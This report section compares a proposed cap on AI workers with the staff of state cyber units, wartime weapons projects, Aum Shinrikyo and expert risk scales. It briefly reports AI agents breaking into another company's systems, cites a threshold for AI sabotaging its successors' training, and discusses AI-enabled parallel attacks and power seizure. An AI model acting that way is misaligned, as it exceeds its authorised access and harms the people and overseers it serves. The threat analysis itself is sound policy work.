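Researchers have little evidence for counting the staff of state cyber units directly. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant estimated that Unit 61398, a military hacking unit in Shanghai, employed hundreds or perhaps thousands of people, based partly on the size of its twelve-storey building. Estimates for all of China are unlikely to be more precise, since even a careful study of one unit with a known address left a tenfold range.

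The people who make the estimates often have an interest in the answer too. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told a congressional budget hearing in 2023 that Chinese hackers would outnumber the bureau's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1 even if all of those staff worked only on China. The ratio may well be correct, but he was requesting funding and gave neither of the numbers behind it.

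The size of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, is similarly hard to estimate. A common estimate is about 110,000 staff, with some 10,000 at headquarters and the rest in provincial and local bureaus. In 2024 the BBC reported an estimate that up to 600,000 people work on intelligence and security in China, and some accounts give that figure for the ministry alone. The ministry does the work of both MI5 and MI6, and its local bureaus do much of the domestic part, so the total depends heavily on how many local security officials an analyst includes. Neither figure shows how many of the staff spy abroad or break into networks.

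The estimates for North Korea come from South Korea, its main adversary. South Korea's defence ministry put the North's cyber personnel at about 6,000 in a 2014 white paper and 6,800 in later editions, and the South's intelligence service raised the estimate to 8,400 in 2024. The steady figures suggest a consistent method, but South Korea doesn't publish it and has reasons to stress the threat. The figures also appear to include support staff, since South Korean reports in 2014 put the number of professional hackers at about 1,200, roughly a fifth of that year's total. A force of this size can do great damage. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

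Israel does not disclose the size of Unit 8200, the military unit that intercepts communications and conducts cyber operations. Press estimates range from about 5,000 to 10,000 people. The unit resembles the NSA more than the Cyber Mission Force, so these figures include translators and analysts as well as hackers. Many members are conscripts of about 18 to 21 who leave after a few years, so a large part of the staff is always in training or new to the work.

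No reliable public figure exists for the size of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. A total would be a poor guide to the number of hackers because the GRU also commands brigades of special forces. A 2017 survey by Zecurion, a Russian company, estimated that the Russian state had about 1,000 people in its cyber troops across all agencies. That seems low for a country that has attacked so many foreign networks, and Zecurion had some reason to make the government look restrained. American prosecutors have identified two GRU units that specialize in hacking, but their indictments name individual officers and do not estimate how many people each unit employs.

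### How the low count compares

The table sets the low count of 100,000 AI workers against each organization. It uses staff without contractors wherever the figures allow.

| Organization | Staff | Date | Basis of the figure | Whom it covers | Low count as a multiple of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK National Cyber Force | 3,000 | Hoped for by about 2030 | Reported target | All personnel | 33 |
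| MI6 | 3,934 | March 2024 | Official | All employees | 25 |
| US Cyber Mission Force | 5,113 | End of 2024 | Official audit | Members of operational teams, including support teams | 20 |
| MI5 | 5,665 | March 2024 | Official | All employees | 18 |
| GCHQ | 7,549 | March 2024 | Official | All employees | 13 |
| North Korean cyber units | 8,400 | 2024 | South Korean estimate | Probably hackers and support staff | 12 |
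| Israel's Unit 8200 | 5,000 to 10,000 | Past decade | Press estimates | Soldiers in all roles | 10 to 20 |
| US Cyber Command and aligned units | 14,542 | End of 2024 | Official audit | All military and civilian staff | 6.9 |
| CIA | 21,575 | 2013 | Leaked budget | All roles | 4.6 |
| NSA | About 37,000 | End of 2025 | State document and unnamed sources | Civilian and military staff | 2.7 |
| All US military cyber organizations | 60,763 | End of 2024 | Official audit | Everyone assigned, including network staff | 1.6 |
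| Chinese cyber forces | 20,000 to 180,000 | 2010 to 2017 | Foreign estimates | Varies, some include private experts | 0.6 to 5 |
| 16 US intelligence agencies | 107,035 | 2013 | Leaked budget | Employees and some contractors | 0.9 |
| China's Ministry of State Security | 110,000 to 600,000 | Recent estimates | Press and researchers | Local bureaus, perhaps other security staff | 0.2 to 0.9 |

The low count is larger than any single agency or cyber unit whose size is known with any confidence. It is also larger than the NSA, CIA, GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 combined, which have about 76,000 staff. It is just below the 2013 total for the whole American intelligence community. It may also be below the size of China's cyber forces or its Ministry of State Security, but the Chinese estimates are too imprecise to tell.

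The low count is equivalent to 420,000 employees by hours worked, more than any organization in the table except the Ministry of State Security at its highest estimate. The middle count of 700,000 exceeds that estimate too.

Most of the human staff in the table could not work on one problem together, because intelligence agencies restrict who may see what so that one traitor can't reveal everything. A CIA officer abroad, for example, usually knows nothing about a colleague's sources in the next country. An AI system under the cap could share information among all its agents if its owner allowed it. A state agency is therefore more like a collection of small teams than one large workforce, and the number of people who carry out one operation might be a better benchmark.

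### The number of people in a known operation

Governments rarely describe their own cyber operations, so outsiders estimate a team's size from the evidence it left behind. The best-studied case is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

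The security company Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, plus managers and testers. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky, another security company, thought a team of ten would have needed at least two or three years. These estimates imply roughly 3 to 30 person-years of core work. They cover only the software, not the work of the spies and engineers who learned about the plant. The full operation may have involved several times as many people, but even 300 would have been less than 1% of the NSA's staff.

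By far the highest published estimate for a single operation is for the intrusion through SolarWinds, an American software company, which became public in December 2020. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told a Senate hearing in February 2021 that at least 1,000 engineers had probably worked on it. About 18,000 customers received a compromised update. The intruders then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House, which blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

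Several security specialists doubted the number. Microsoft inferred it from the amount of effort it saw and did not publish the calculation, so outsiders could not check it. The company was also one of the victims, and a breach looks more excusable if the attacker had many people. Smith said that the main malicious code had only about 4,000 lines, which a handful of programmers could have written. The rest of the operation needed more people, since the intruders had to choose among thousands of potential victims and read what they stole. But that work needs analysts more than engineers, and Smith's figure may include everyone who contributed over several years. It is best read as an upper estimate.

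Criminal charges give a lower limit on a team's size. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of one GRU unit over several operations, including the 2017 release of NotPetya, a destructive program that did about $10 billion in damage worldwide by the White House's estimate. The real team was probably larger, because prosecutors charge only the people they can identify. Even so, the indictment attributes some of the costliest cyber attacks on record to a few named officers.

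| Operation | People involved | Kind of estimate | Teams of that size within the low count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | 5 to 10 core developers | Security companies' estimates, software only | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| NotPetya | At least 6 | Officers named in an indictment | Up to about 17,000 |
| SolarWinds | At least 1,000 | Microsoft's disputed estimate | 100 |

Nobody could use 100,000 workers to run 10,000 operations like Stuxnet, because each one would need its own intelligence about the target, and Stuxnet also needed access to specialized equipment for testing. The last column shows only that staff numbers would not be the limit. For SolarWinds, 1% of the low count would have been enough if Microsoft was right, and much less if its critics were right.

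A single attack therefore takes far fewer workers than any of the three counts under the cap. The unmonitored 16-chip cluster in MIRI's draft treaty, which equals a few dozen to a few hundred workers, would already match the core Stuxnet team in number. Whether it could match that team in skill depends on the model, which neither limit restricts directly. The larger counts are more relevant to the work of a state's remaining staff, who watch thousands of targets for years and read far more material than any one team could.

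## Historical records: wartime weapons projects and small weapons teams

During the Second World War, governments set tens of thousands of people to work on a single goal. The headcounts of these projects are better evidence of what a large workforce can do on one problem than those of intelligence agencies, which split their staff among thousands of separate tasks. Historians now have many of the personnel records, which show what the staff did as well as how many there were.

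### Two totals for the Manhattan Project

The American-led Manhattan Project built the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Published figures for its staff differ by a factor of almost five. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, which reprints a US Energy Department history, gives about 130,000 people at the peak and compares the project's labor force with that of the American automobile industry. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* gives well over 600,000.

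Both totals are about right. In a blog post, the historian Alex Wellerstein traces them to a once-secret personnel report (Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). The project's contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, but they had made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946 because workers kept leaving. In a typical month in the spring of 1944, a fifth of the construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, quit or lost their jobs. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 of the hires came before the war ended. The number of individuals is uncertain because his estimate assumes that the project replaced about 17% of its workers every month, and because some people may have been hired more than once.

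Wellerstein prefers the cumulative total, since he wants to know how many people it took to make the bomb. The peak headcount is more useful for comparison with an inference cap. A cap limits how many AI workers can be active at once, and AI agents do not quit because of illness or poor housing.

The low count of 100,000 AI workers is about four fifths of the Manhattan Project's peak staff. Adjusting for working hours raises that share, though by less than it would in a comparison with a modern office. From September 1943, construction crews at Hanford worked 54 hours a week, after an attempt to cut the week to 48 hours had driven away electricians and steamfitters. AI workers that never stop would work as many hours as about 310,000 people on that schedule, or two and a half times the peak staff.

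Most of the 125,310 people did work that an AI agent cannot do, so the first ratio does not show that Aguirre's cap keeps an AI workforce a little below the size needed to build an atomic bomb.

### Builders, plant operators and scientists

The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the project, classified its contractors' staff each month as either construction workers or operations and research staff. In June 1944, about two thirds were construction workers, with 84,547 in construction and 40,763 in operations and research. As crews finished the plants, the construction share fell to about one third by May 1945, when operations and research peaked at 68,928 and 34,815 construction workers remained. Any breakdown of the project's staff therefore needs a date.

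Most of the people in operations and research operated factories. In August 1945, one contractor, Tennessee Eastman, had 22,500 employees at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. The monthly table lists these operators in the same column as the physicists and chemists, so it gives only an upper limit on the number of scientists.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was tiny by comparison. Wellerstein estimated from a chart in the personnel report that it had "a couple thousand people at most", too few to show up clearly on the chart. The chart counts contractors' employees but not soldiers, many of whom worked in the laboratory. The Army eventually allotted its detachment there 3,956 officers and enlisted personnel. The full staff may have been two or three times Wellerstein's number, although the allotment was a maximum and some of the soldiers would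 have been guards and clerks.

About 10,000 seems a reasonable estimate of the technical staff across the whole project, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that. By the time of Hiroshima, the Manhattan District had individually selected more than 3,600 soldiers for their scientific or technical skills. Adding about 2,000 civilians at Los Alamos gives 5,600. The rest allows for staff at university laboratories in Chicago, New York and Berkeley, and for engineers whom du Pont and other companies brought in from their own plants. The total is, by coincidence, close to the number of technical staff at today's frontier AI laboratories.

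| Group | Staff | Date | Low count (100,000) as a multiple | Middle count (700,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Manhattan Project contractors | 125,310 | June 1944 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Operations and research | 40,763 | June 1944 | 2.5 | 17 |
| Scientists and engineers, rough estimate | 10,000 | 1944 to 1945 | 10 | 70 |
| Los Alamos, civilians only | 2,000 | 1944 to 1945 | 50 | 350 |

The low count of AI workers is a little smaller than the whole project's workforce but about ten times the size of its scientific and engineering staff. If those staff also worked 54 hours a week, the AI workers would put in about 30 times as many hours. Clerks, draftsmen and managers did mental work too, and including them might double the human total and halve both ratios. The AI workforce would still be several times larger than the group it could replace.

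A fair comparison counts only the human jobs that AI workers could do, because a worker-equivalent is a unit of mental work. An AI workforce ten times as large as the technical staff would not necessarily have built the bomb, or built it ten times faster, since the project still needed the other 115,000 people. The Manhattan District's history describes repeated shortages of manual workers, which more physicists would not have solved. In June 1943 the work at Oak Ridge was in danger of falling behind schedule because it lacked about 300 laborers. A year later the project was short of 2,500 electricians, and the government arranged to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time.

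How much a project has to build depends partly on how well its scientists understand the task. The Manhattan Project built several kinds of uranium plant at Oak Ridge because nobody knew in advance which would work best. With more or better analysis beforehand, the government might have built fewer of them, so extra mental labor could have replaced some of the physical labor. We can't tell how much from the employment records.

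A headcount also understates the importance of the scientists. The Manhattan District's officials thought many scientists demanded excessive salaries, but paid them because, according to the officials' history, the project could not succeed without them. They also found chemists and physicists as hard to recruit as the much larger numbers of workers with common skills.

Despite the Manhattan Project's size, the vast majority of its workers did not know what it was trying to accomplish, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Spotlight*. This secrecy made it harder to recruit and keep the many workers the project needed, because officials could not tell them why their jobs mattered. Soviet spies inside the project still passed its secrets to Moscow.

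Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet Union used about 600,000 people to build its first bomb, tested in 1949. This workforce was no smaller than the American one, even though Soviet scientists knew that a bomb was possible and had stolen information about the American design. The estimate is rough, and the Soviet government could put prisoners to work on the project. But one would expect similar totals if most of the labor went into mines and plants, where a stolen design would save little work.

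### Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, the English country estate where Britain read enciphered German messages, is a much closer match for a workforce of AI agents. The government's codebreaking organization had about 130 staff in 1939, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018), and 8,955 by January 1945, according to the historian Christopher Smith in *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021). Other accounts give nearly 10,000, perhaps because they use a different month or include different outlying sites. Even the lower figure is more than the organization's successor, GCHQ, employed in 2024.

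Bletchley Park's staff included mathematicians, linguists, translators, indexers and people who sent and received messages. Hardly anyone did construction work or ran a chemical plant. Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park*, which presents the museum's own account, also mentions drivers and people who kept the site running. Three quarters of the staff were women, few of them older than 24. On a simple count, nearly everyone did work that belongs in a comparison with AI agents, and the low count is about 11 times the total.

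Smith's account of the staff's work suggests that the simple count is too generous. He argues that Bletchley Park resembled a factory more than the gathering of eccentric professors in popular memory. Its best-known machines, the bombes, searched for the settings of the German Enigma cipher machine, and each needed ten operators to run around the clock. The operators came mainly from the women's branch of the Royal Navy, which supplied 159 people in March 1942 and 2,546 at the peak in late 1944. Managers found some of the machine work so monotonous that they decided to introduce "factory methods".

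About 400 more operators and technicians ran a punched-card index of old messages. If all the naval women also ran machines, about a third of the staff tended equipment. A modern computer would do those jobs without an operator, so an AI workforce would not need to fill them. Leaving them out reduces the benchmark to about 6,000 people, and the low count is then 17 times that size.

Bletchley Park also depended on a separate British service of about 10,000 people, which intercepted the radio messages. The service's largest stations employed over a thousand operators each. According to a memorandum reproduced in Dayton Codebreakers' *Personnel numbers*, a US naval laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that worked on codebreaking machines had up to 1,207 staff in 1943. With the interception service, the British total is about 19,000, and the low count is then only about five times as large. Radio operators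 had to listen and write quickly, which software can now do, but they also needed aerials in the right places around the world.

The codebreakers believed they were short of support staff. In 1941 four of the leading ones bypassed their superiors and wrote to the prime minister, Winston Churchill, complaining, among other things, of a lack of women to do essential auxiliary work. The organization was also short of machines. In the summer of 1941 it still had only about six bombes, and quarrels over who could use them contributed to its chief's removal the following year. Hiring more mathematicians would have done little to ease either shortage.

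It is hard to measure what the 8,955 people achieved. The historian Harry Hinsley's often-repeated claim that their work shortened the war by at least two years can't be tested, and he had worked at Bletchley Park himself. They kept their work secret from Germany, although one translator, John Cairncross, passed intelligence to Moscow.

### The German rocket and Soviet biological programs

The commonly quoted totals for two other large programs need to be broken down in the same way before they can serve as benchmarks. The German army and air force developed rockets and flying bombs at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, where up to about 12,000 people worked at once. They included laborers, some of them prisoners and other forced workers, so the design staff was considerably smaller. Smith reports that the rocket project, led by the engineer Wernher von Braun, received as much as two billion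 Reichsmarks. The V-2 rocket killed several thousand people, far fewer than the atomic bombs, and more prisoners than that are generally thought to have died producing it.

The usual figure for the Soviet biological weapons program in the late 1980s, roughly 60,000 people, is the recollection of Ken Alibek, a senior official who left for the United States in 1992. It includes staff at production plants as well as research institutes, some of which also did civilian work. The program's weapons were never used in a war, but an accidental release in Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people.

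The low count is eight times the total for Peenemünde and less than twice the total for the Soviet program. Both ratios would rise if the scientists could be counted separately, as happened with the Manhattan Project, but it is harder to say by how much.

### Three physicists and a design on paper

These programs were large because governments were in a hurry and had to build factories. Designing a weapon can take far fewer people. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which developed American nuclear weapons, started the Nth Country Experiment to see how hard it would be for another country to design an atomic bomb without secret information. The laboratory chose physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had little or no experience of nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019).

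David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and Pipkorn left in 1966, so the team usually had two or three members. They could use any published source and the laboratory's computers, but they could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that an expert might give something away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The physicists finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. The documents come from the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains declassified records.

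The laboratory concluded that the design was credible, and Dobson later recalled being told that the bomb would have produced an explosion about the size of Hiroshima's. But nobody built it, and the test that concluded the experiment was hypothetical. The Energy Department still withholds most of the technical content, so outsiders have to rely on the judgment of the laboratory's experts, who knew a great deal about which weapon designs work.

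Los Alamos used a few thousand person-years during the war, roughly a thousand times as much work as the experiment. The three physicists had a much easier task. They knew that a bomb could be built, they could read two decades of published research that the wartime scientists did not have, and they did not have to deliver a working weapon. The wartime headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many people a later project would need for the design, because a small team can read published knowledge that took thousands of people to produce.

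Skill also mattered a great deal. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the experiment's report, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory hired selectively and ranked the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank also thought documents alone were a poor way to pass on the understanding needed to make a weapon, much of which comes from practice and from working with experienced colleagues.

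The physicists' country would still have needed material and a workforce. The report estimated that plants able to supply a small arsenal would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, including salaries for several hundred people. Running the plants would take about a hundred times as much labor every year as the whole design had taken, not counting the labor to build them. A reactor and its processing plants would also be harder to hide than three people working at desks.

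An AI workforce would save labor mainly on design, which already took few people. Even the 16-chip cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored would run more workers than the experiment's team had, but all the workers in the low count would not produce any of the fissile material. Headcount therefore seems a weak basis for limiting nuclear weapons work. A limit of three workers would be far too strict to be practical, and even a limit of 100,000 would not prevent a design.

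### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had people and money but achieved little with them. It began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and came to believe it should hasten the end of the world. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. By membership, it was larger than Bletchley Park. It owned around two dozen properties, had offices abroad and spent millions of dollars on its weapons programs.

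The sect repeatedly attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1993, on targets that included the Japanese parliament and the areas around two American naval bases. These attempts appear to have harmed no one, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing at least 13 people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Smaller chemical attacks had killed and injured people earlier.

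Most of what is known about the biological program comes from interviews with imprisoned members in *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). Bleek relies heavily on that study and worked on its early stages, so the two accounts are not independent. The members were describing events from almost two decades earlier, and some were on death row. The main result, that the biological attacks failed, doesn't depend on their memories, because there were no known victims.

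The sect's 10,000 members are a misleading headcount for its weapons work. About a dozen people in the leader's inner circle personally carried out the sect's crimes, including the attacks. Others worked at its production sites, often without knowing what they were making, just as most Manhattan Project workers did not know about the bomb. The group that planned and understood the weapons work was therefore probably closer in size to the core team behind Stuxnet than to an intelligence agency.

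Within that group, the sect lacked the right skills more than it lacked people. The head of the biological program had trained in veterinary medicine and begun a doctorate in virology, but he had little practical experience with bacteria. At the launch of his study, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said of biological work, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He thought that a properly trained chemist could get much further by following written instructions. If he is right, extra workers who only read and write would help less with biology than with chemistry, unless their advice could make up for the missing experience.

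Bleek thinks the biological program would have failed even if the sect had solved its first problem, because it faced several more obstacles. He blames much of the failure on bungling. The leaders moved quickly from one idea to the next, and also looked into plasma guns, earthquake machines and prospecting for uranium in Australia. A future group might be more competent, so the failure is weak evidence about how hard the task is.

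Secrecy also hindered the sect, whose fear of investigators held it back more than anything they did. It avoided ordinary suppliers for its biological work because it feared that the police could trace the purchases. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land deal, and the sect, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities, which the police knew nothing about. In 1993 officers took samples after neighbors complained of a foul smell from one of its buildings, but nobody tested them until after the attack on the underground.

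### Drawing a rule from a few cases

The Nth Country Experiment shows that designing a serious weapon does not always take a large team, at least if the laboratory's verdict was correct. Aum Shinrikyo's biological program shows that thousands of members and plenty of money are not always enough to succeed. Neither conclusion needs a larger sample, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something always happens.

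Estimating how often small teams succeed, or how much each extra worker adds, would take many more cases. These two cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of headcount. The physicists had a stable employer, a clear task and no need to make anything, while Aum had an erratic leader and wanted a weapon it could use. The difference in outcome could come from skill, the type of weapon, the standard of success or all three. Bleek advises taking generalizations from Aum "with a grain of salt".

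He counts only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. The other was the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and journalists in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that a single scientist at an Army laboratory was responsible. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove his guilt. If the FBI was right, one experienced specialist did more harm with biological weapons than a sect of 10,000. That supports the view that skill matters more than numbers, but it is only a second case.

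The sample is also biased. Large government programs leave archives and buildings, and groups that attack people attract investigators. Small groups that tried and gave up usually leave no public record, so there were probably more failures than we know of. Successful secret work is missing too, especially work by states that never used the weapons they made. Historians also tend to study projects that changed the course of a war, which makes large, successful organizations look more typical than they are.

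The sizes of the wartime projects do not show the minimum staff required either. The Manhattan Project ran several expensive efforts in parallel to save time, and Bletchley Park employed thousands of people to do what a cheap computer now does. Each project had enough people to succeed under wartime conditions, but a smaller staff might have done the same work more slowly or with better tools. Without records of comparable projects that tried with fewer people, we cannot tell what the minimum was.

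## Expert scales that tie team size to danger

There are too few historical cases to show how danger grows with headcount, so experts who need a figure have had to choose one. RAND, an American research organization, has published the most explicit scale, which runs from a lone hacker to a team of a thousand. AI companies compare their models with science graduates, rare specialists or their own staff. Others start from the number of people who do AI research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared future AI with the population of a country.

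### RAND's five tiers of attack

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) divides attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and describes each by the people, time and money behind it. The report is meant to help AI companies protect their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions.

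| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
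| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The tiers describe operations rather than organizations, so a skilled hacking group belongs in OC2 when it attacks a target it cares little about. RAND thinks the top cyber powers can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. If each operation occupied 100 people for the whole year, that would take at least 10,000 people, about twice the US Cyber Mission Force and a quarter of the NSA's staff. The tier's numbers are at least compatible with what we know about agency staff.

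Headcount is only part of each definition. OC5 has ten times as many people as OC4 but a hundred times the budget, and it assumes infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. RAND notes that a state that already has these tools spends far less on each new attack than it would starting from scratch. A newcomer with 1,000 equally skilled workers would therefore fall short of OC5. The number of attackers hardly matters for insiders. RAND puts a single disgruntled employee in OC3 alongside teams of ten because defending against either takes a similar investment.

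The low count of 100,000 AI workers is as many people as 1,000 OC4 teams or 100 OC5 teams. Counted in working hours, those workers could put in the 100 person-years of an OC4 operation in about two hours. The operation itself would take longer, because attackers have to wait for a target to open a message or connect a device.

Extra workers might be more dangerous as additional teams than as members of one larger team. RAND's experts scored how likely a single operation in each tier was to succeed with each method of attack, and RAND warns that making many attempts raises the chance that one works. The scale has no tier for an attacker who can launch a thousand OC4 operations at once, as an AI workforce of this size could if its agents were skilled enough.

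The numbers are based on expert judgement. RAND developed the tiers in consultation with experts and interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and security staff at AI companies. It describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum and acknowledges that it reduced funding, expertise, workforce and prior access to a single scale. The experts agreed more about what attackers in OC1 to OC3 could do than about OC4 and OC5, the tiers closest in size to an AI workforce. Public records can't settle the disagreement because, according to many of the national security experts, most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

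In RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the tier definitions word for word and apply them to the theft of research ideas. They held a workshop with 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal an idea, compared with 38 for weights. Some of the 44, such as using exposed passwords or approaching former employees, looked feasible even for OC1. An idea can leak in a conversation, so one person may be enough to steal it, and the danger posed by a given headcount therefore depends on the target.

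Other authors mostly use the defensive side of the scheme, Security Levels 1 to 5, which describe the protection needed against each tier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities built to Level 5. Anthropic cites Level 4 as roughly the protection some future models will need.

### Human references in company thresholds

AI companies publish policies that list the capabilities at which they would strengthen their safeguards. Several of these thresholds refer to people. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four:

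| Threshold | Human reference |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, whom the AI significantly helps |
| New chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team that could do without one of the world's few leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | None |
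| Automated research and development | Large, top-tier research teams, judged by Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers |

The references to weapons are about models helping people. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team is a program with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs of top universities. A model would cross the threshold if it let such a team design and use a weapon as destructive as COVID-19 without recruiting a rare expert. One copy might be enough. This fits the history of Aum Shinrikyo, which lacked the right specialist.

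The misalignment threshold depends on trust and access, so it isn't defined by comparison to a human group. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, for example by interfering with the training of their successors. The closest human comparison is RAND's insider, who is also dangerous because of their position.

For automated research, Anthropic applies two tests and treats either as sufficient. The first is whether its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is whether AI has led, or will lead, to two years' worth of progress in one year, with a trend that seems likely to speed up further. The first test comes closest to a headcount, covering at most about 3,000 people based on the size of the company's technical staff. Because of the cost limit, it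 also depends on how much computing each replacement uses.

These references have changed quickly. In March 2025 Anthropic added thresholds for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research and for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. The current thresholds mention neither, although Anthropic says it may make sense to add earlier research thresholds that are easier to measure.

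The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, similarly set one threshold at the point where AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Unusually, this implies a number, roughly one AI engineer per researcher. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers to AI that could automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. OpenAI's wording may change, since the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

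OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, explains that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's "Critical" level for cyber security because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is the one threshold that a company has recently announced crossing, and it isn't defined by people's skills or numbers.

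None of these policies sets a maximum number of copies. A model slightly below a capability threshold stays below it whether the company runs ten copies or ten million. Anthropic's test of overall progress is a partial exception, because a very large number of mediocre AI researchers might double the pace of research. An inference cap limits the amount of AI activity regardless of what the model can do, so addressing both capability and scale would require both kinds of rule.

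### Enough researchers to speed up AI

*Counting AGIs*, the 2024 forum post that collected estimates of how many AI copies could run, includes an argument for a headcount threshold. The argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the post defines as a system that can do virtually anything a human professional can, without supervision.

The argument starts from the claim that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have produced current progress in AI. AGI could do their job, because improving AI is one of the things people do. If a developer could assign at least as many AI workers to it, progress should accelerate substantially. Better models would then be better researchers, and the gains would compound. With a much smaller AI population, human effort might still account for most of the progress.

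The range is rough, but it fits the estimate that the frontier laboratories have around 10,000 technical staff, a tenth of the low count. By this argument, Aguirre's cap would allow more than enough AI workers for a substantial speed-up if they were as good as human researchers and their operator assigned most of them to research.

The argument is weakest where it infers faster research from more researchers. Adding 100,000 researchers to a field of 10,000 wouldn't necessarily make it move eleven times as fast, because they would share the same computers for experiments and might duplicate one another's work. A smaller speedup could still keep the cycle going, as long as it wasn't too small.

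The post also lists five reasons why runaway progress might not follow the first AGI. AI might stop improving at around human level, because current methods reach a limit or because the last few per cent of human ability are the hardest to match and the most important for research. Governments might impose a pause, especially once systems are obviously as capable as people. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of advanced chips. Companies might hold back under their own safety policies. Training a new model also takes time, often about 100 days for the main run alone.

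The post suggests that together these may be likely enough to prevent an immediate runaway, but it gives no probabilities for them. Most would only delay the process. A company that waits 100 days for each new model can still improve quickly over several years.

The case for voluntary restraint looks weaker than it did in 2024. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Its current policy commits it to delaying a highly capable model mainly if it has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, though it may still pause in other cases. Restraint does happen. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in August 2026 after its agents had broken into another company's systems, but two weeks is a small part of the time it takes to develop a model.

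If one of these obstacles held AI at human level for years, which the post calls an "AI coldsnap", the number of AI workers would matter for a different reason. The available chips would fix that number, and the economic effects would depend on it. A hundred million AIs as productive as typical American workers would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The low count would add less than 0.1% to that workforce, or about 0.3% by hours.

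### A country of geniuses

Amodei's comparison involves far more workers. In 2024 he called the millions of AI copies he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he put the country's population at 50 million. He asked readers to imagine that many people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

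He then asked the reader to imagine being a national security adviser assessing this country, which can take ten cognitive actions for every one that the rest of the world takes. The adviser would worry that the country was hostile, that terrorists might use some of its citizens to cause destruction, or that a dictator or company might use it to seize power. Even a peaceful country might cause mass unemployment, and the rapid change it brought might itself be destabilizing. Amodei thinks an adviser would probably call it the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever".

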